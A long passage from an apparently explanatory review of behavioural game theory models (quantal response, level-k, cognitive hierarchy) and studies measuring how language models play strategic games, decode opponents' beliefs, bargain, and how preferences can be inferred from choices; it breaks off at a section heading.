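Row plays Up with probability p, and Column plays Left with probability q. Row's expected payoff is qX from Up and 1 − q from Down, so Row is indifferent when q = 1/(1 + X). Column's expected payoff is 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so Column is indifferent when p = 1/2. If Row's prize X rises from 1 to 7, Row still plays Up half the time, but Column plays Left an eighth of the time instead of half.

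With softmax errors, the two conditions become

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × ((1 + X)q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (1 − 2p)))

For X = 7 and β = 1, the solution is p = 0.84 and q = 0.33. Row's own prize now affects Row's play. If Row played Up only half the time, Column would be indifferent and would play Left half the time. Up would then be worth 3.5 and Down 0.5, so Row would shift towards Up. Column then moves towards Right, but it also makes errors, so it doesn't move far enough to remove the advantage of Up. As β grows very large, p returns to a half.

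The equations also limit what quantal response can explain. Row can favour Up only if Up is the better action, which requires q to be above 1/(1 + X). If both players have the same β, the probability of Up never exceeds 0.68 for X = 3 or 0.85 for X = 7.

### Level-k and quantal cognitive hierarchy

Level-k models begin with a level-0 player, who does not think about the opponent's reasoning. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players toss a coin in matching pennies, a level-1 Row plays Up whenever X is greater than 1. A level-1 Column is indifferent, because Row is equally likely to play either action. A level-2 Column expects Up and plays Right, and a level-3 Row expects Right and plays Down.

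A cognitive hierarchy instead lets each player expect a mixture of all the levels below its own. The usual assumption is that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = τᵏ × e^(−τ) / k!

Quantal cognitive hierarchy adds softmax errors. A player at level k ≥ 1 applies softmax to the expected utility of each action against opponents from levels 0 to k − 1, in the proportions that f gives them. If P(a | k) is the probability that a player at level k chooses action a, the prediction for the whole population is

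P(a) = Σ f(k) × P(a | k)

The sum runs over all levels. The table compares the models for X = 7, with indifferent players tossing a coin.

| Model | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, β = 1 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Level 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Level 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, β = 1, τ = 1 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

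#### The player at the bottom

Everything in a hierarchy rests on level 0, and a coin toss is often a poor description of someone who isn't thinking strategically. Such a player would hardly choose an action that always pays everyone badly. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, built level 0 from simple rules instead:

P(a | 0) ∝ w₀ + Σ w(f) × f(a)

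Here f(a) is 1 if rule f recommends action a and 0 if not, w(f) is the weight on that rule, and w₀ is the weight on choosing at random. Their preferred version has four rules, which recommend the action with the best possible payoff, the best worst case, the fairest possible outcome, or the best payoff if both players do the same thing. None of these rules requires a belief about the opponent's goals.

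They fitted quantal cognitive hierarchy, the model that had best predicted people's play in their earlier work, to 13,863 human choices in 142 games. When level-0 players were assumed to choose at random, their estimated share was 37 per cent. It stayed at 37 per cent with the four rules but rose to 65 per cent when the model also took account of the size of the payoffs. The same people can therefore look mostly strategic or mostly non-strategic, depending on how the modeller assumes non-strategic players choose.

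Matching pennies has the same ambiguity. A Row player that goes for the largest payoff in the game plays Up, and so does a level-1 player, which compares the expected payoffs of both actions against an opponent equally likely to play either one.

### How language models play matching pennies

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave this game to six language models, with X equal to 1, 3 and 7 in the units used above. Each model played both roles in separate one-off games against "another participant" and reasoned before answering. The prompts varied the names and order of the actions, and the table gives the averages.

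| Model | Up, X = 3 | Left, X = 3 | Up, X = 7 | Left, X = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 19.4% | 95.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 33.6% | 97.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 16.2% | 99.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 2.3% | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2% | 47.4% | 96.9% | 46.9% |

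When playing as Row, all six models responded to their own prize, which quantal response predicts but equilibrium does not. People do the same. In the 2001 experiment that Foster adapted, 96 per cent of people played Up at X = 7.

Quantal response equilibrium still fits these results badly. At X = 3, four of the models played Left less than 25 per cent of the time as Column. Down is Row's better action against such a Column, yet all four favoured Up as Row. Luna's choices avoid this contradiction, but fitting them requires a β of about 11 as Row and 0.7 as Column. Nemotron's also avoid it, but only because, as Column, it picked whichever action came first in the prompt in 95.5 per cent of its replies. However, the models had no reason to think they were facing a copy of themselves, so their beliefs about the opponent could differ from their own play in the other role.

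Level-k models allow for such a difference. In the replies that Foster read, Gemini as Row usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Up worthwhile, and as Column it always predicted that the large prize would attract Row. Foster classifies this as level 1 reasoning as Row and level 2 as Column. But a level-2 Row also plays Up, because it expects a level-1 Column, who is indifferent between Left and Right. Level 2 can therefore explain both of Gemini's usual choices. Gemini may also have recognised the game, since it named the researchers who ran the 2001 experiment in the reasoning summaries for 42 per cent of its Row replies at X = 3 and a base prize of $100.

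#### Knowing the mixture but not playing it

Many of the models worked out the equilibrium and then played a single action anyway. In one reply, Gemma noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, but it chose Up because it had to pick something. In the Column replies that Foster read, Haiku sometimes played Right because Right has the larger equilibrium probability, and sometimes played Left because Left could give the two players more in total. Haiku's share of Left looks close to equilibrium only because these choices happen to average out near the equilibrium mixture.

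Foster tested whether the models could carry out a mixed strategy at all by giving them the probabilities and asking them to choose an action. When told to choose one action with probability two thirds, five of the models chose it every time and Nemotron chose it nearly every time. When given a tool that returned random numbers, all six chose actions at close to the stated probabilities.

The models responded differently when offered the same random-number tool in the game. Haiku used it in nearly every decision, and its share of Up fell to 50 per cent at X = 3 and 55 per cent at X = 7. Its earlier preference for Up was therefore largely a failure to randomise, although mentioning the tool may itself have suggested randomising. Gemma used the tool in only 7 per cent of decisions at these prizes and still played Up at least 96 per cent of the time.

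Two other results are evidence against reading the averages as softmax noise. At X = 1, where neither action has an advantage, every model's average as Row was close to 50 per cent, but only because the order of the actions varied and each model chose whichever came first in the prompt at least 96 per cent of the time. Multiplying all the prizes by ten changed no model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points. If β per dollar were fixed, the answers that three of the models gave without reasoning should have changed more, because they were far less one-sided.

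### When a few players follow a rule

Heuristics can affect a game even if the agent of interest never uses one, because a calculating player has to allow for opponents who do. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, combine quantal response equilibrium with a non-strategic type. In the notation of the mixed model, the population plays

P(a) = w × P(softmax response to the whole population) + (1 − w) × P(a | 0)

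Suppose that 30 per cent of Row players always go for the largest prize, which means playing Up, and that the rest calculate without error. Column is indifferent only if Rows play Up half the time on average, so the calculating Rows play Up about 29 per cent of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 ≈ 0.5). They offset the rule exactly, so someone who looks only at the average would not notice it.

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that calculating players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma imitate the rule instead. Suppose each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Two calculating players, Ann and Bob, play three rounds. Both will defect in round 3, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 2, or therefore in round 1, and both end up with 0.

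Now suppose Ann thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob follows the rule "cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect". The following play is then an equilibrium.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Bob, if he calculates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Bob, if he follows the rule | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

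Ann learns nothing about Bob in round 1, so in round 2 she still puts the chance that he follows the rule at 10 per cent. If she cooperates in round 2, she earns 10 + 11 over the last two rounds if Bob follows the rule and −1 if he calculates, an average of 0.1 × 21 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. If she defects, she earns an average of 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. In round 1, cooperating is therefore worth 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 to her, and defecting is worth 11. A calculating Bob earns 10 + 11 = 21 by hiding his type for one round and only 11 by defecting at once.

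With a 10 per cent chance of facing a rule-follower, the players thus both cooperate in at least one round instead of defecting in all three. In longer games, smaller chances are enough. For the rule of copying the other player's last move, Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the probability of the rule-following type but not on the length of the game.

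Early cooperation is poor evidence of why an AI agent cooperates, because a cooperative objective, a cooperative rule and selfish calculation can all produce it. The last rounds are more informative, because a selfish calculator defects then, while an agent with a cooperative objective or rule may not. A modeller also has to consider what the agent believes about its partner, since a selfish calculator would defect from the start if it were certain that its partner was one too.

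### Estimates of strategic depth

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a hierarchy to measure how many steps ahead language models reason. They ran 22 models 30 times on each of 13 games. Their formula is close to quantal cognitive hierarchy, except that precision rises with level, β(k) = γ × k, where γ depends on the game. They measure depth by the mean level, τ. The table gives the estimates for four models.

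| Model | Opposed interests | Coordination | Mixed motives | Opponent of unknown type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| o3-mini | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The estimates vary more between games than one would expect if each model had a fixed capacity. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also had inconsistent effects. It raised the estimate for Claude 3 Opus from 1.1 to 4.3 in the basic game of opposed interests but lowered it from 3.4 to 0.3 in the basic coordination game. Jia and colleagues conclude that context strongly influences how the models reason.

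Part of the variation probably comes from the measure. If a game has two actions and every player above level 0 picks the same one, the share of choices that go to that action is 1 − e^(−τ)/2, so τ depends only on how often the model picked it. Many published estimates equal the value this formula gives for a whole number of choices out of 30, such as 0.916 for 24 choices, 1.322 for 26 and 1.609 for 27. In such cases τ measures how consistently the model picks that action, and a rule that always picked it would receive the highest score.

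A model's objective can also distort the estimate. The estimate of 0.1 for o1 in the mixed-motive game, which resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, corresponds to 17 choices out of 30. An agent that can't see why defecting gives it a higher payoff would choose this way, but so might one that understands this and gives some weight to the other player's payoff.

### Limited reasoning or a low opinion of the opponent

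Even a sound estimate of level has two possible meanings. A level-k player acts as if its opponent were at level k − 1, perhaps because it can't reason any further or perhaps because it thinks the opponent can't. Evans and Prokopenko describe a model by Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta that separates the two. A simplified version is

observed level = the smaller of (own limit) and (believed level of the opponent + 1)

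An agent that could reason five steps ahead but expects a coin-tosser will play at level 1.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) had the same players face different opponents. In each game, three players each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average won £3. A player who expects the others to average 50 should choose about 29, and one who expects 29 should choose about 16. In equilibrium, everyone chooses 0.

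The 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. If these choices measured depth of reasoning, the students would have moved from level 1 to between levels 1 and 2. Their ability had not changed between games, but they always played the language models later in the session, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. More students chose 0 against the language models, and those who did cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their tendency to cooperate. Both models had chosen 50, so any lower number would have beaten them.

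Language models can also overrate their opponents. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles people had chosen in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o came closer to the human choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose.

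Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of choice to the predictions GPT-4 Turbo made without step-by-step reasoning. The most informative model implied that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes predicted as if people weighed probabilities correctly and sometimes as if they ignored probabilities altogether.

These predictions were about gambles and may not carry over to games. In Foster's experiment, Qwen usually treated Column's two actions as equally likely when it played Row, which an agent that overrates its opponent would be unlikely to do. It had also worked out the equilibrium in every reply that Foster read. Its low level as Row therefore reflects its assumption about Column, not an inability to reason further.

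A modeller can estimate an agent's assumptions about the other player by varying the payoffs. Up is the better action for Row if the chance of Left is above 1/4 when X = 3, and above 1/8 when X = 7. If Gemini chose the better action given its belief, it put the chance of Left above 1/4 in about 64 per cent of its replies and above 1/8 in nearly all of them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a more direct method, decoding the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activations.

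An experimenter can test whether reasoning or belief sets an agent's level by changing the description of the opponent. If the agent plays at level 1 against "another participant" and at level 3 against "an expert in game theory", its belief about the first opponent limited its level. If it stays at level 1, it may have reached its limit, or it may have ignored the description. Announcing the opponent's exact strategy helps separate these explanations, because the agent then only has to choose the best response. An agent that fails this test has a problem with calculating or with using what it reads, so a deeper model of its opponent would not help it.

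## From observation to belief to action in games with hidden information

An agent's choices alone seldom show whether it misjudged its opponent or judged it correctly and then chose a poor action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) separates belief from action by decoding models' estimates of hidden facts from their activations at the moment of choice. The study used three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, with prompts that asked only for an action.

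### Three games with a hidden fact

The first game is a two-player matrix game with actions A and B, repeated for up to 30 rounds. The model sees every past move and the payoffs, which are random numbers between 0 and 10. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to work out.

The second game is an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, a simplified card game. Three copies of a model each receive one card from a deck of 20, and the hidden fact is an opponent's card. They bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card still in play wins.

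The third, The Chameleon, is a party game played here by four copies of a model. Three know a secret word from a list of 16, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if it escapes the vote or guesses the word, so the others need clues that show they know the word without giving it away.

### Decoding a belief

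A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into probabilities:

belief = softmax(W × h + b)

Here h is the list of several thousand numbers that one layer of the model holds as it finishes reading the prompt. The researchers chose W and b to predict the hidden fact in games where they knew the answer, and left the model unchanged. For the matrix games, they fitted the probes on 65 per cent of 4,000 games, used 15 per cent to choose settings, and tested on the other 20 per cent. Keeping the formula linear limits how much reasoning the probe can do. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models questions directly, such as which card an opponent was most likely to hold.

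Decoded beliefs were more accurate than verbal ones for four of five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the matrix game, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not use an ordinary probe and instead measured how closely the activations resembled the model's own representation of each word.

This comparison favours the probe, which has learned from many labelled games, including how these models bet when they hold a high card. The direct question includes no examples. So even if the probe's estimate is better, that doesn't show that the model could have reported it.

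A probe might also do the inference itself, using past moves that the activations only store. To check this for Llama, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor directly on the moves and payoffs. It did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which can mostly be found by counting moves. It did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so Llama must have done part of the inference for those.

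#### Chained inferences

Decoding became less reliable when the model had to combine several inferences. In one version of the matrix game, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, each with its own probability of playing A. The model had to estimate how often the opponent played A and pick the closer type. For the larger models, probes identified the type more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

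A harder version divided the rounds into red and blue, with a different probability for each colour, and accuracy fell below 65 per cent. In the hardest version, the prompt gave each type's payoffs instead of its strategy, so the model first had to work out how each type would play in equilibrium. Accuracy stayed low or fell further, in some cases almost to chance.

In the harder versions, a more flexible probe and the models' direct answers lost accuracy in the same way as the linear probe. This suggests that the decline is not due to the models storing the answer in a form that a linear probe misses. Lack of evidence does not explain the drop from the simple version to the red-and-blue one either. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered, identified the type more accurately in the red-and-blue version, probably because two pairs of strategies offer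 more chances to tell the types apart.

### Measuring whether beliefs follow Bayes' rule

A belief can be accurate on average and still respond badly to new evidence. The Bayesian coherence coefficient measures this response. For each new move it compares two numbers:

observed update = log odds after the move − log odds before it

expected update = ln(P(move | type 2) / P(move | type 1))

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of type 2 against type 1. Under Bayes' rule, the two updates are equal. The coefficient is the correlation between the two updates over many games.

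In one of the study's prompts, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. If the opponent plays A, the expected update is ln(0.63/0.28) = 0.81, which should raise a belief of 0.5 in the second type to 0.69. If the model's belief rises only to 0.6, the observed update is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, half the expected update.

A model whose updates were always exactly half the expected size would still have a correlation coefficient of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The slope of the line relating observed to expected updates measures the size of the response, and would be 0.5 for this model.

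Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) introduced the coefficient in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. They calculated updates from the probabilities that models gave to pieces of text, such as the name of a favourite novelist before and after a remark about literary taste. Larger models had higher coefficients, up to 0.74, but every model updated too little, and the slope for the largest model in each family was between 0.33 and 0.48. None of the models had instruction training or more than 15 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues also warn that text probabilities may not be the beliefs a model acts on. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the same difficulty, since a language model's probabilities concern the next token, not how strongly the model believes something.

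Sobotka and colleagues applied the coefficient to decoded and verbal beliefs and found that it declined as games went on. For decoded beliefs, it fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two. Llama's slope in the matrix games started close to 1 and then dropped, so the model responded less and less to new moves. The coefficient for the verbal beliefs of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 also declined, but more slowly.

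An agent could produce this pattern by using a shortcut: tracking only the share of moves that were A. Under Bayes' rule, every A counts for 0.81 however many moves came before it. An agent that tracks the share will respond less each time, because one move can change the share by up to 1/2 in round 2 but only up to 1/20 in round 20. It may estimate the opponent's strategy well and still fail to become more confident as evidence accumulates. Testing an agent on two histories with the same share of A, one of 5 moves and one of 25, would show whether the amount of evidence affects its belief.

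### From belief to action

To measure what the models lost at the second stage, the researchers calculated the best response to each decoded belief in the matrix games and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own choices. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games.

That percentage overstates the problem, because a game counts as having room for improvement if the model gives the inferior action even a small probability. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's payoff was 34.4 per cent of the way from random play to the best possible play, which is equivalent to choosing the better action 67 per cent of the time when games are weighted by the payoff at stake. Choosing the best action given its decoded belief would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap.

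Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the model holds accurate beliefs and fails to turn them into good actions. But much of this loss has little to do with beliefs about the opponent. When payoffs are random, one of the two actions is better whatever the opponent does in half of all games. The example prompt in the paper is such a game. B pays 9.6 against A and 7.9 against B, while A pays 4.2 and 4.4. A player who ignores the history can also do well in the other games by choosing the action with the higher average payoff. With payoffs and opponents drawn uniformly at random, this rule covers 87 per cent of the distance:

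| Way of choosing | Distance covered from random to best play |
|---|---|
| Llama's own choices | 34% |
| Higher average payoff, ignoring the history | 87% |
| Best response to Llama's decoded belief | 97.5% |
| Best response to the true strategy | 100% |

Llama could therefore close more than four fifths of the gap between its play and the best response to its decoded belief just by comparing the payoffs in the prompt. The belief-action gap is real, since Llama's actions are not the best ones given the decoded belief, but they would also be suboptimal under almost any other belief.

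#### A preference for the letter A

Part of the explanation is that Llama favoured the letter A. When the best response to the decoded belief was A, Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9. When the best response was B, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. Listing B first did not change this, so the preference was not for whichever option came first.

A mixed model can reproduce Llama's overall level of play. Suppose a model answers "A" out of habit 56 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the better action with probability 0.89. It chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time when A is better and 39 per cent of the time when B is better, an average of 67 per cent. Averaging over the two letters would make the habit look like low precision, as in the forced choices of Mazeika and colleagues.

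The prompt also says that players may adapt their strategies, although the opponent never does. A model that acts on this statement might sometimes give up an immediate gain to influence later rounds. That could justify some departures from the best response, but probably not a preference for one letter.

#### Changing the belief

If a decoded belief guides action, changing it should change what the model does. The researchers tested this by steering, adding the probe's weights to the activations as a vector. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it made when the new belief was true. In the matrix games this happened in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at about chance, and so did the models in The Chameleon, where the vector came from the weaker method for decoding words.

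A result of 70 per cent is stronger than it looks, because in half of the random matrix games an agent that calculated perfectly would choose the same action whatever it believed. If steering worked at chance level (50 per cent) in those games and 90 per cent of the time in the others, the overall rate would be 70 per cent.

The researchers also stated the decoded belief in the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and weakened their preference for A, but it did not reliably raise payoffs in any of the games. In the matrix games there was little to gain, because even perfect knowledge of the opponent adds only 13 points over a simple comparison of payoffs. A model that is told about the opponent still has to make that comparison itself.

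#### More recent models

Commercial models do not give access to their activations, so the researchers used the beliefs these models stated in words. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the gap between belief and action in games with two actions. The best response to its stated belief would have earned a higher payoff than the action it chose in only 8.5 per cent of trials. In games with three actions, the figure rose to 28.1 per cent. The model also favoured one letter, though a different one, B.

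GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed little preference for either letter. Sonnet wrote down a belief about the opponent in its reasoning before it chose, which may have helped for the same reason that a belief in the prompt helped the smaller models. Reasoning would also have let both models compare the payoffs, which is probably the larger benefit in games of this kind.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

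A probe can show that activations contain information without showing that the information influences the model's choice. Fifteen rounds into a matrix game, a probe could recover the opponent's first move from Llama's activations almost perfectly, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the first move was governing Llama's play. The decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy might likewise have no effect on Llama's choices.

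Sobotka and colleagues reply that every component of such a network begins by applying a linear map to the same activations, so the next component can easily access whatever a linear probe can find. By their definition, a model that doesn't use an accurate, accessible estimate has failed to convert belief into action, whatever the reason. They also found that in Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, just before the model's next action became more predictable in layers 35 to 40. This is consistent with the model inferring the opponent's type and using it to choose an action, but a correlation between layers cannot establish that.

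Their definition suits an engineer who wants to know what a better decision procedure could extract from the model, but predicting the model's behavior requires the probability the model actually uses when it acts, which may differ.

Another of the study's results seems to separate belief from action. The researchers gave the models the payoffs in all three versions of the type-guessing task. In the version where the type was hardest to decode, Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time and Qwen 86 per cent. Both did worse in the easier versions. The researchers suggest that the models may have gone straight from the past moves and payoffs to an action, without identifying the type.

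This result is hard to interpret because opponents in the hardest version play equilibrium strategies. As in the inspection game, an opponent that mixes its actions in equilibrium makes the other player indifferent between its own actions. In the paper's example prompt, actions A and B are both worth about 6.4 against the first type of opponent and 6.1 against the second, so neither is a mistake. The high scores may depend on how the researchers counted such ties.

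Swapping the labels reveals the preference for a letter without any decoding, so the objection to probes does not apply to it. The objection does not apply to the loss of payoff either, since Llama's choices were far from the best response to the opponent's true strategy and fell short of the best response to its own verbal belief. The steering results still show only that the decoded direction has some influence on play in the matrix games. Together, these findings do not establish that the models knew what to do and failed to act on it, because the loss could equally come from a model that never compared the payoffs.

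### Beliefs during written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may connect belief and action more closely. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents. The researchers interrupted it after each sentence of its reasoning and recorded the probabilities it gave to each type of opponent and each action.

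| Opponent | Identifies opponent: before reasoning | After | Probability of best action: before reasoning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Moves at random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Cooperates until the first defection | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Copies the model's last move | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

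For every opponent, changes in belief within a stretch of reasoning predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. The belief about a player who always cooperates typically settled 40 per cent of the way through, while the action settled only near the end. This is better evidence that beliefs guide choices than decoding at a single moment, but it is still a correlation.

The results in the table could also have a simpler explanation, that reasoning makes this model defect. Defection is the best action against the first three opponents, and against the fourth once the model has provoked it. This would explain how the model played well against a random opponent that it rarely identified. The copying opponent provides a test because cooperation is the better strategy against it. With the game's payoffs and a 70 per cent chance of another round, steady cooperation has an expected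 total payoff of 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10, while steady defection has one of only 5 + 0.7/0.3 = 7.3. Reasoning made the model play worse against this opponent. The model's beliefs still mattered, since it tended to cooperate in the rounds where it identified the copying opponent correctly.

In almost 95 per cent of the rounds where the model ended up wrong about the copying opponent, it had held the right belief earlier in its reasoning. Some of these reversals may have been reasonable, because the model could see only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection a player who copies looks the same as one who always defects.

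### Negotiation, poker and hidden roles

Negotiation provides the clearest evidence that agents can know something about another player without profiting from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B bargain over ten terms of a car deal, such as price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Agents given this list described those priorities accurately in their reasoning, usually well before the negotiation ended.

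The information did not help the side that had it. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the ideal deal), informing only the seller raised the buyer's result from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the expected gain did not appear. When agents conceded something the other side wanted, they usually got nothing in return on their own priorities. The final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price. Requiring each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted in exchange did not make deals more efficient, and fewer negotiations ended in agreement when both sides were informed.

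Following the opening price looks like a shortcut, but the sellers' concessions could reflect their objective. A seller that gives some weight to the buyer's satisfaction would use what it knows about the buyer's wishes to satisfy them. Consistent with this, the combined result of the two sides rose from 1.10 to 1.15 when both were informed. Varying how strongly the instructions tell the seller to look after its own interests would help distinguish a poor strategy from a generous objective. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) makes the belief easier to score by having the agent report an estimate of the other side's limit with every offer.

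Evidence from poker points more towards the first stage, from observation to belief. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini grade the reasoning of five models from 0 to 2 on several measures. Agreement between reasoning and action scored 1.53 to 1.88. Factual accuracy, which includes judging the strength of a hand, ranged from 0.18 for the smallest model to 1.73. One small model reasoned that it should fold and then raised, but mistaken beliefs were the larger problem for the weaker models. In one case GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak, although the hand had about a 60 per cent chance of winning. Because a language model graded only 20 samples of reasoning per model, the broad ranking of the two faults is more reliable than the exact scores.

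In games with hidden roles, players must also judge evidence from others who may be lying. *SocialGym* (2026) compares players' votes against hidden opponents with random voting, and checks whether players vote as they publicly said they would. Votes alone cannot show whether a player misjudged the evidence or voted against its own suspicion. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) records an observer's beliefs about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation in Werewolf. If the observer's suspicion rises but its vote doesn't change, it may have failed to act on its belief, or it may have a strategic reason to vote for someone else.

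## Inferring preferences and shortcuts from the same choices

A player in Werewolf who suspects one person and votes for another may have made a mistake, or may have a goal that the vote serves. Anyone who estimates goals and errors from the same choices faces this problem, because different combinations of goals and errors can produce the same behaviour. If the observer assumes nothing about errors, no amount of behaviour is enough to identify the agent's goal.

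### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for an agent made of two parts. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, much as utility does. The planner p is whatever turns R into actions, including every bias and shortcut. The observer sees only the agent's policy π, the full list of what it does in every situation:

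π = p(R)

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

Suppose a purchasing agent accepts every contract with positive expected profit and declines the rest. Four very different agents would behave this way:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Profit | Takes the action with the highest expected profit |
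| Losses | Takes the action that is worst by its own standards |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of responses |
| To respond exactly as it does | Takes the action it values most at that moment |

Watching the agent for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two better-known limits on inferring rewards from choices. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the optimal choices unchanged, so an observer cannot infer the scale of the rewards. This is harmless because the ranking of outcomes also stays the same. Other uncertainty about a rational agent's rewards disappears once an observer has seen the agent act in enough environments.

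The four agents will also make identical choices in future, so a modeller who only wants to predict this agent can use whichever description is most convenient. The difference matters to someone who wants to keep the goal and replace the planner. If the company gives the inferred goal to a more capable purchasing agent, the new agent will make money if the goal came from the first description, but lose money as efficiently as it can if the goal came from the second. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the new agent does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall under some goal that fits the evidence.

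#### Simplicity does not decide it

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's choices cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any goal and planner that reproduce the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so together they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The descriptions of the last two agents in the table need only that program and a line or two more, so they are close to the minimum length. The agent that wants losses needs the same description as the one that wants profit, plus two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple.

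They also argue that the explanation people would find sensible is longer than these odd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as a bias. They acknowledge that this part is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for an agent that computes its choices from a goal, because the shortest program for its policy may already contain the goal. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the odd ones, and simplicity could not be used to choose between them.

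When an agent's choices fit more than one goal, its inner workings may help identify which goal it has. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a full house at poker, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money, estimate her chance of winning from the cards, and call because it is above one half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, estimate her chance of winning from his behaviour, and call because it is below one half. Reading her algorithm separates the two goals only if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really is that. The same doubt applies to beliefs decoded from a language model's activations.

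### Adding assumptions about errors

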